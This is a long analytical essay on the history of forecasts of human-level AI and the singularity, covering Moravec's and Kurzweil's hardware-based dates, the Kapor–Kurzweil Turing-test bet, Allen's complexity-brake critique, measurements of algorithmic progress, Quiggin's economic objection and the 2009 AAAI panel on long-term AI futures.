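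Hanson also objected that Moravec had picked his examples from chess, vision and speech. Many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they thought progress there required more computing power. They had chosen problems where progress seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and faster chips might not help with those. Moravec replied that intelligence would need enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge, and that companies selling robots would gather the knowledge.

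Events have favoured Moravec on this point, though through language models rather than robots. The models acquired broad knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, so computing power turned out to be a way of obtaining knowledge too. Moravec had described this kind of learning in 1998. Large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots, would learn from big sets of examples, and the makers would copy the results into every robot they sold.

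Many other forecasters relied on hardware. *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, compiled by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, includes a 1996 calculation by Yudkowsky that put the singularity in 2021. David Waltz predicted in 1988 that hardware would reach human level in 2017, but allowed perhaps twenty more years for the AI, a delay that all forecasters who use this method have to guess.

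### Kurzweil's law and the date of 2029

Kurzweil attributed the falling price of computing to a "law of accelerating returns," which holds that evolution, in biology or technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so the time between important advances shrinks. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, a Scientific American article, he reported that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

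The *Singularity is Near Appendix*, which accompanies his 2005 book, has a simple model of the process. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates. If it accumulates at a rate proportional to V, then

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, which gives dV/dt = abV

where a and b are constants. This is exponential growth, so the model has no infinity point like Solomonoff's, and Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. He adds that the rate itself rises over time, as spending on computing grows.

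Kurzweil's threshold for human-level AI was a machine with the computing power and the software of one brain. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he explains that four methods of estimating the brain's power gave between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He used the highest figure, a hundred times Moravec's 1998 estimate, to be cautious. In an earlier talk, Edge's *The Singularity*, he had expected $1,000 to buy about that much computing power in roughly twenty years. The RTX 5090 graphics card reaches about a hundredth of that in ordinary arithmetic, though it can do many more operations at lower precision.

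Kurzweil accepted that his claims about software were more controversial than those about hardware. He mainly argued that scientists would copy the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, as were the databases of results, and he expected researchers to understand how all of the brain's several hundred regions worked by the mid-2020s. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. Combining these arguments with his hardware forecast, he predicted that computers would be able to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

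AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction of his argument, notes that Kurzweil showed brain science was speeding up but did not measure how far it still had to go. He therefore could not show that it would finish in time. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the work gets harder as it advances. Developers built the most capable AI systems without first mapping the brain, so even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, he will have been largely wrong about how it would be developed.

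### How he arrived at 2045

The date of the singularity comes from a comparison between machines and the whole human race. AI Impacts sets out the arithmetic, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ calculations a second make 10²⁶, and this total hardly changes from year to year.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year it will add 10²⁶ calculations a second. That equals all human brains together.
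3. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. The same trillion dollars will then add 10³⁵ a year, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil placed the singularity at the third step. He thought the second changed human capability too little to qualify, even though the world would by then be building computing power equal to all of humanity's every year. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why profound disruption should require a factor of a billion. A lower threshold would put the singularity earlier on the same curve.

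The date also depends heavily on the growth rate. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per $1,000 takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allowed about 13 years for them, or one every five months. The third step would come in the early 2060s if computing power per dollar doubled every year, as it did when he wrote, and in the 2090s if it doubled every two years.

Because 2045 is a threshold on a smooth curve, nothing has to happen suddenly in that year. Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that "the singularity is not a discrete event", and by the definitions used in later debates he is a gradualist. He compared the singularity to the growth of the internet, which doubled as regularly from 10,000 computers to 20,000 as from 10 million to 20 million. The later doubling changed the world, though only a few thousand scientists had noticed the earlier one. Like Good, he expected machines to redesign themselves in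 ever faster cycles, but he treated this as part of the curve. He placed the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI and expected people to merge with the machines during those years.

Kurzweil repeated both dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to the publisher's description, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and by 2045 people will connect their brains to it and become a million times more intelligent. Kurzweil had also given 2045 in 2005, but he was then comparing all machines with all people, while the publisher describes a change in each person. In September 2026 he still held to both dates, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a news report on the Hungarian site ma.hu.

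### Disagreement about the brain's power

Moravec and Kurzweil used figures for the brain's computing power ranging from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's paper alongside Hanson, reached 10¹⁶ by counting signals between clusters of neurons in the cortex. He also doubted that the retina, a thin and highly specialised sheet, was representative of the rest of the brain, which is a dense three-dimensional network. Moravec replied that counting signals measures the brain's activity, whereas only its useful output matters. He allowed 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron and admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real one, but he assumed that an efficient program could do the work of a thousand neurons without imitating each of them.

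Because computing power grows exponentially, even large errors of this kind shift the forecast date by relatively little. A brain ten times as powerful delays the date by 3.3 doublings, so the entire range from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ shifts it by about 13 years if computing power doubles every year and 27 if it doubles every two. This is a good defence of a forecast like "some time this century", but 27 years is too wide a margin for a date as precise as 2029. The defence also holds only while computing prices keep falling. A minority at the workshop Vinge cited thought that the largest computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak, which would add 33 doublings.

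### The chart of milestones

*The Singularity Is Near* also contains a chart, "Countdown to Singularity", of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The points lie close to a straight line, with the time between milestones shrinking from billions of years to a few years.

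The writer Kevin Kelly criticized the chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. The chart stopped about thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended its line, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then.

The time axis causes this. A logarithmic scale of years before the present can show a thousand years ago, one year ago and one day ago, but it never reaches zero. A falling line on this scale therefore implies endless milestones just before whatever date the author chooses as the present. If Franklin measured from 1800, events millions of years old would hardly move, and the line would point to his own time.

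The choice of milestones adds to the effect. People know recent history in more detail, so they may list the telephone, the computer and the personal computer separately but treat a hundred thousand years of stone tools as one event. Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen convenient milestones by plotting fifteen independent lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, which showed the same acceleration. This makes it unlikely that one person's taste produced the line, but the lists were all compiled by modern people, who probably shared the tendency to divide recent history more finely.

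In his 2006 response, Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that a forecaster can extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and that he had drawn the chart only to show that change had accelerated. This objection does not affect his dates of 2029 and 2045, which he derived from the price of computing plotted against calendar years. But it does mean that the chart, the most famous picture of the approaching singularity, is not evidence for when the singularity will come.

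Kelly reposted the essay in early 2026. A reader objected in the comments on his newsletter that a smooth curve can still lead to an abrupt change, for example when a system's rules shift once a steadily rising quantity reaches a certain level. Kelly appears to have replied, conceding the point and saying that such a change could come "any day now".

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet on his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against him. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and machines and try to tell them apart. The stake in *Bet 1* of the Long Now Foundation's Long Bets (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil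 does.

Kurzweil (2002) gives the rules of the bet in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. The computer and the people may invent life stories. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The rules exclude anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even from outside the body, so the judges may not use AI to help them.

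In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) gave reasons that had little to do with computing power. People have bodies, senses and emotions, and most of what they know about these things is tacit and unwritten. A machine that learned from scanned books would miss it, and a clever judge would find the gap. He could picture a machine winning a quiz show or getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, but he doubted it could match human imagination. Kurzweil replied in his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that machines would have bodies too, both real and virtual.

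Kapor's argument about books now looks weak. Language models learned mainly from text, and they can discuss toothache or grief well enough to fool many people in a short conversation. He may still be right that a machine will not fool a determined judge for two hours.

In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy, had passed a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking and did not treat the result as settling the bet. He published a conversation in which the program kept asking where he lived after he had told it several times. Kurzweil concluded that the world had entered "the era of premature announcements", according to Business Insider.

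More recent results are much stronger. Rao (2026) reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two language models had convinced people they were human. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Under the terms of the bet, judges have two hours with each candidate, so they can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.

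The bet has three years left to run. By October 2025, 525 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered a question that Barnett (2020) posed in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and their combined forecast gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. A smaller group forecast when an AI would first pass a long Turing test with well-informed judges trying to expose it. Their median estimate was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds that an AI will pass such a test by the bet's deadline.

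## Allen against Kurzweil: does research get harder as it advances?

Kurzweil's dates assumed that software would keep up with hardware. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist at Allen's investment company, Vulcan, disputed that assumption in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an essay published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Allen had founded an institute for brain research in 2003, so he knew the science Kurzweil relied on. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later.

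### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argued that running the software of 2011 on faster computers would not make it intelligent, and that nobody knew how to write intelligent software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides their argument by three ways people might learn to create it. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, engineers could duplicate a brain, or AI researchers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

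Understanding the brain by then would take a huge acceleration in neuroscience, and they saw no sign of one. They wrote that major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*). They also thought that research gets harder as it advances, an effect they called the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they usually need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and they have to keep extending their theories to fit what they find.

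Engineers would need more than a map of a brain to duplicate it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats the essay's comparison with a bird, in which a programmer with a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together. The writer Lincoln Cannon disagreed in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that scanners let people simulate systems they do not understand. The evidence of the time favoured Allen and Greaves. Biologists had published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but 25 years later nobody could simulate the worm's behaviour faithfully.

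Allen and Greaves thought building a mind from scratch would be no easier. Deep Blue played chess, and IBM's Watson had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but neither could apply its skill to anything else. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

AI Impacts comments that the essay offers too little evidence to test these claims. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, a forecaster needs to measure both the speed and the remaining distance before ruling out a particular date. Kurzweil's argument about brain science also lacked these measurements.

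### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. He accepted that individual discoveries are unpredictable but compared them to the molecules of a gas, which move at random while the gas as a whole follows precise laws. The comparison works for the price of computing, which depends on thousands of small improvements whose irregularities average out, but it works less well for a science held up by one missing idea.

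Kurzweil's best evidence on software came from linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had calculated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

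Grötschel's example was unusually favourable, with algorithms doubling the speed about 15 times and hardware about 10 times, so that algorithms contributed roughly 150 percent as much as hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises a broader survey by Katja Grace, who found that algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace considered even that optimistic, because people tend to measure fields that are progressing quickly.

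A faster linear-programming algorithm gives the same answer sooner. Allen and Greaves were concerned with software that could do things no existing program could do at any speed, and Grötschel's figures provide little evidence of progress toward that.

### What the size of the genome shows

Allen and Greaves had written that evolution individually refined every structure and circuit in the brain. Kurzweil answered that the genome is far too small to hold that much detail. He had made a similar argument in 2010, when Gizmodo published an attack on it by the biologist P. Z. Myers. The arithmetic goes as follows:

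1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or about 750 million bytes. (Kurzweil rounded this to 800 million.)
2. Much of the genome is repetitive, and compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this is a million lines of computer code, fewer than many commercial programs contain.

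Kurzweil was right that the genome cannot specify each circuit. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would fill some 460 trillion bytes, about 18 million times as much as Kurzweil's estimate allows. The genome must therefore contain general rules for growing a brain, and chance and experience must determine the rest.

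Myers objected that nobody can work out the brain's design from the genome. Cells use the genes to make proteins, which fold and interact throughout an embryo's development, so a programmer who started from the genome would have to reproduce all of that. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to start there. He expected researchers to study the brain itself, and used the genome only to estimate how much information its design contained.

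But a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. A few lines of code can draw the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endless detail that mathematicians have studied for decades. Language models are a closer comparison. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a program of about 600 lines, not counting the standard libraries it uses, that trains a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The result is a network of 124 million numbers, and nobody could work out what information the network contains by reading the 600 lines.

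A short recipe may also be hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of 25 million bytes, and evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce this one. The genome argument makes it plausible that a fairly small learning program, given enough experience, could produce a mind. It doesn't show how long people would take to write such a program, or whether they would understand the resulting mind.

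### Curves that level off

Other critics thought that technology as a whole would slow down. Growth that begins exponentially often ends as an S-curve, like a population of bacteria filling a dish. The usual equation is

N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and m the time at which N reaches half the ceiling.

In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis, whose data on milestones Kurzweil had used, fitted an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen lists of milestones. He preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked. The same reasoning implied that the universe was about halfway through its life, though lists of milestones are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

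In 2005, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, divided counts of important innovations by world population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. But innovations per person can fall while the total rises. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the rate could have fallen by three-quarters without any fall in the number of innovations. Huebner also found that American patents per resident peaked around 1915. They have since passed that level, though changes in patent law may explain part of the rise.

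Kurzweil agreed that every technology levels off, but argued that another then takes over. In his talk for Edge, he described how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and how transistors then continued the trend. By his count, integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the series. The fact that successors arrived in time in the past doesn't guarantee that they always will, and Solomonoff had admitted that he took future successors on faith.

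The data could not settle the argument, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential at first. The gap between them, as a fraction of the exponential, is N/K, the quantity's current size divided by its ceiling, so a quantity at 1 percent of its ceiling is only 1 percent below the exponential. Von Foerster's population figures typically differed from his formula by about 7 percent. With errors that large, a forecaster could easily miss the bend until the quantity had reached 7 percent of its ceiling, when fewer than four doublings remain before the halfway point. Critics also cannot tell from early data where the ceiling is, and a ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the bend by about ten doublings.

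### Hofstadter changes his mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also suspected that Kurzweil's curves would level off. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he had raised a more basic doubt, that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, just as a giraffe's brain is. If so, the complexity brake would eventually stop research on the brain altogether. In 2008 he doubted that the singularity would come within the next couple of centuries.

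By 2023 he no longer believed this. In a podcast interview that summer, he said that progress in AI had upset some of his core beliefs, and that AI might soon be as far beyond people as people are beyond cockroaches. He had not expected such fluent language from networks whose signals travel in only one direction for each word they produce. He wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had thought when he wrote his book.

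Hofstadter had good reason to resist this conclusion, which frightened him and contradicted much of his life's work. That makes his reversal more persuasive than a similar statement from someone selling AI. But he was reacting to what the programs could do and had no new evidence about how fast they would improve.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers can now measure the kind of software progress that Allen and Greaves doubted. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that

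score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Because the tests overlap, the equation puts models from different years on one scale, even if they never took the same test.

Scores on any single test level off near 100 percent, but the ability of the best models rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Whether this progress is exponential depends on the units. It is linear on the ability scale, but Ho and colleagues calculate that it corresponds to about a 7.6-fold increase each year in the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

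To separate the effects of software and hardware, they compared the trend in ability with the computing power used in training. They estimate that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, so a developer could match a model a year later with about a sixth of the computing power. The table compares this with Grötschel's figures and with the main result of *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which measured the computing power needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program.

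| Task | Period | Total gain from algorithms | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1988–2003 | 43,000 times | 2.0 times |
| Mixed integer programming (a harder relative) | 1991–2008 | 30,000 times | 1.8 times |
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44 times | 1.7 times |
| Language models | Recent years, to 2025 | Not applicable | About 6 times |

The last figure covers every improvement that extra computing power does not explain, including better training data as well as better algorithms.

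Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, takes a similar view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

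Some of these gains may depend on hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one method saves 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Without bigger computers, the method would have helped little. Davidson guesses that the effect on companies' own measurements is small, because they probably repeat them every few months, before the size of training runs has changed much.

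### Is the brake visible?

Progress has not slowed. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an index based on the same method, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, and that the change came in about April 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have since been improving about twice as fast again on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI is helping with the research. METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

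Technology can keep improving steadily while research gets harder, if people increase their effort enough to make up for the difficulty. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving on schedule because companies hired the extra researchers. The AI researcher François Chollet had used a similar pattern in 2017 to argue against an intelligence explosion.

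Bloom's figure gives a rough estimate of the brake's strength. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 1.15 times as much work as the one before. In the halving series, machines do the research, and doubling their speed halves the time the same work takes. Growth therefore runs away as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. By this measure, the brake on chips was real but much too weak to prevent a runaway. The calculation assumes that AI research gets harder at the same rate as chip research, and that research needs only thinking.

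It also needs computers for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by only 46 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computers. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic from METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half.

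### Ability without a theory of the mind

Allen and Greaves were right that faster computers would not be enough, but wrong that better software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers without that understanding trained large networks to predict text, then rewarded them for completing tasks, and got programs that could translate, write code and prove theorems. The bird analogy fits this outcome better than they intended, since people built aeroplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird. Their forecast for 2045 could still come true, even though their main reason for it has proved wrong.

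Kurzweil was right that software would improve exponentially, and he came closer than Allen to seeing how. He pointed out that Watson had acquired much of its knowledge by reading millions of pages, including Wikipedia. But he expected human-level AI to come mainly from copying the brain's methods, so the success of language models is better evidence for his optimism about software than for his reasons for it.

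### Quiggin's economic objection

Even if computing power and software both improve exponentially, the economy may not, as the Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He republished the review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

His argument turns on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when a price falls. If the elasticity is ε, spending on computing is proportional to

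(price)^(1 − ε)

When the elasticity ε is exactly 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and total spending does not change. Suppose computing makes up 5 percent of the economy and its price halves ten times. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending falls by a factor of 32, to less than 0.2 percent of the original economy. With an elasticity of 1.5, it rises by a factor of 32, to more than the whole original economy, so the rest of the economy would have to change radically. Quiggin called this a knife-edge. For decades the elasticity has been close enough to 1 that computing's share has stayed roughly constant, even though the machines have improved enormously.

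This is a good reason not to infer economic growth from a chart of computing power. It is a weaker argument against the singularity, because past elasticities come from machines that people used as tools. A machine that could replace workers in most jobs would have far more uses, and demand might respond very differently. Something can also bring a large benefit while taking a small share of spending. Households spend little on electric light, for example, because it became so cheap.

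Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents, if they arrive, would take over the economy. When he reposted the review on 29 November in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) described an alternative in which AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves many other fields largely unchanged, and investors lose most of the money they put into data centres. He thought this was "looking a bit more plausible", but added that nobody could tell for sure.

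## The AI profession's own verdict: the 2009 AAAI panel and the 2016 poll of fellows

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, asked a panel of well-known researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. In August 2009, two years before Allen and Kurzweil argued about the singularity in *MIT Technology Review*, the panel's chairs reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion.

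### The panel

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was elected president of AAAI in 2007. Until then the society had paid almost no attention to the social effects of AI, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015). Horvitz had been friendly with I. J. Good, who called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and noticed that people outside the field now treated Good's 1965 essay like a Bible. He thought researchers should ask what they could do in advance about a bad outcome, even if they considered it unlikely.

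Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's page on the study lists 25 members, including the chairs. The members included Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, who worked on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, who built self-driving cars; and David Waltz, who had made his own forecast of human-level hardware. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were not members, though the panel's terms of reference discussed Good's and Vinge's ideas.

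The members split into three groups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the group on the pace of progress and the possible loss of human control. Milind Tambe's group studied the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, and Waltz's studied ethical and legal problems. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

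The panel met at Asilomar, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genetic material between organisms. The biologists had halted some experiments, and their meeting led to guidelines that let the work continue. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they chose Asilomar partly for this symbolism, but mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They thought the two meetings were alike only in their concern with scientists' responsibility to society. The biologists had faced a sudden new ability, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace many of its researchers found disappointing.

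### The interim report

The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a "coming singularity", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. McAllester's group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted people to focus more on shorter-term problems they could act on. The panel still saw value in research on how to check what complex computer systems might do.

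Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish several kinds of it. They expected technical work to show how likely each was. This is hard to reconcile with the advice about the public, because it is difficult to know that an event is unlikely before anyone has defined it.

An exchange that summer shows how the possibility of an intelligence explosion depends on the definition of intelligence. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) discussed the panel in his blog post *The Singularity*, and a reader replied with an argument that an explosion is impossible. If machine A can build machine B, then A can in principle do anything B does by simulating it step by step, so B cannot be more intelligent. The reader added that the argument fails if intelligence means what a machine can do in a reasonable time. Suppose each new machine is a million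 times faster than the last, and designing the next one takes a million times as much work. Each machine then takes as long to design as the one before, and speed grows exponentially without limit.

The report gives few reasons for the panel's scepticism. It mentions a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but does not explain it. The closest it comes is the remark about disappointing progress, which is some evidence that human-level AI was far away but little evidence about how quickly superintelligence would follow.

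The report also gives no dates. Panel members presented their work in Pasadena in July 2009, and the programme entry for the session, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), still described Tambe's subject as the nature and timing of disruptive advances. A month later, the interim report instead listed a group on "shorter-term challenges". The chairs promised a final report, but according to a 2012 reprint of the interim report, the final one had not yet appeared. AAAI's page on the panel still has only the chairs' report and some slides.

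Khatchadourian later listed some of the open questions behind the scepticism. Nobody fully understood what intelligence was or whether it had an upper limit. To become much more intelligent, a program might need to gather knowledge slowly from experience as well as improve its software, and it might break if it rewrote itself. These are good reasons to be unsure about an intelligence explosion, but they don't show that one is unlikely.

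The panel did better on nearer problems. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study people in depth and then secretly act against them, though it knew of no case at the time. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reported that the researchers had asked what a criminal could do with artificial speech that passed for a human voice. AAAI (2025), the report of a second presidential panel, described romance scams in which AI changes the scammer's face during a live call.

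### Complaints from people who expected superintelligence

One reader complained online of finding nothing the panel had published to justify its position. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the advice itself. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He reasoned that minds have a physical basis and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible. This supports the possibility of such machines better than it supports his date. He accepted that people might keep control of the machines, but worried that the owners might use them to support dictators or put everyone else out of work.

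The 2012 reprint came with two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He thought the most promising route was research inspired by the brain, such as deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Vinge was milder and picked out points he agreed with, including the value of better tools for collaboration, which he considered the most important way to ensure a good outcome.

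### Disagreement within the panel

McAllester, who led the group on loss of control, disagreed with the general mood. He told Fortnow that the singularity would definitely happen eventually and could happen within a couple of decades. He expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people could easily converse with computers. People would notice it when automated help systems became actually helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer turns itself into a better one, then repeats the process. He thought machines would have to reach the second milestone before they could do everything people can.

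Chatbots reached McAllester's first milestone in the early 2020s. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, but people still run the process, so the second milestone has not clearly been reached.

McAllester disagreed with his colleagues, telling Khatchadourian that it felt like hubris to claim 99 percent certainty that the next fifty years would be safe. He could object to that claim without thinking an early explosion probable. The report gave no number for "low likelihood", which could mean one chance in five or one in a thousand, so two members could agree that an explosion was unlikely and still disagree about whether to prepare for one.

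Fortnow disagreed with McAllester for a different reason. He believed that no machine could achieve human self-awareness and reasoning, so the singularity would never come. The panel's report did not use this argument.

### How opinion changed after 2009

Selman remembered the panel's attitude as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." His slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, describe a different attitude among "a good fraction" of AI researchers about five years later. He gave no survey figures, but he knew the field well and had helped to write the sceptical report.

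He thought the main cause was that computers had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of work. Researchers already had methods for reasoning, searching and planning, but had assumed that something else would supply the sensory information. Stanley, Thrun's self-driving car of 2005, had driven more or less blind. Once machines could perceive their surroundings, engineers could connect the older methods to the real world.

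Selman also saw the success of deep learning as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware determines the pace of AI progress. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed far more computing power and data than anyone had then. He admitted that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

Mitchell went to Asilomar thinking Kurzweil was far off in his predictions. By 2015 he was less sure how far away human-level AI was. He told Khatchadourian that AI has a very long way to go if the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks, but that if it depends on perhaps 23 general mechanisms, researchers might find them all. Computer vision had turned out not to need a million tricks, and he no longer felt there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew.

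The speed of progress still surprised some experts. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before computers could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the program did not understand the images, but conceded that human intelligence might work the same way.

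Better machine vision was a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but it was much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because being able to recognise a dog does not make a program better at designing programs.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, was running the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle by 2016. He doubted the surveys in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which suggested that researchers expected human-level AI within decades. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. AAAI elects fellows for their contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the poll's wording and results.

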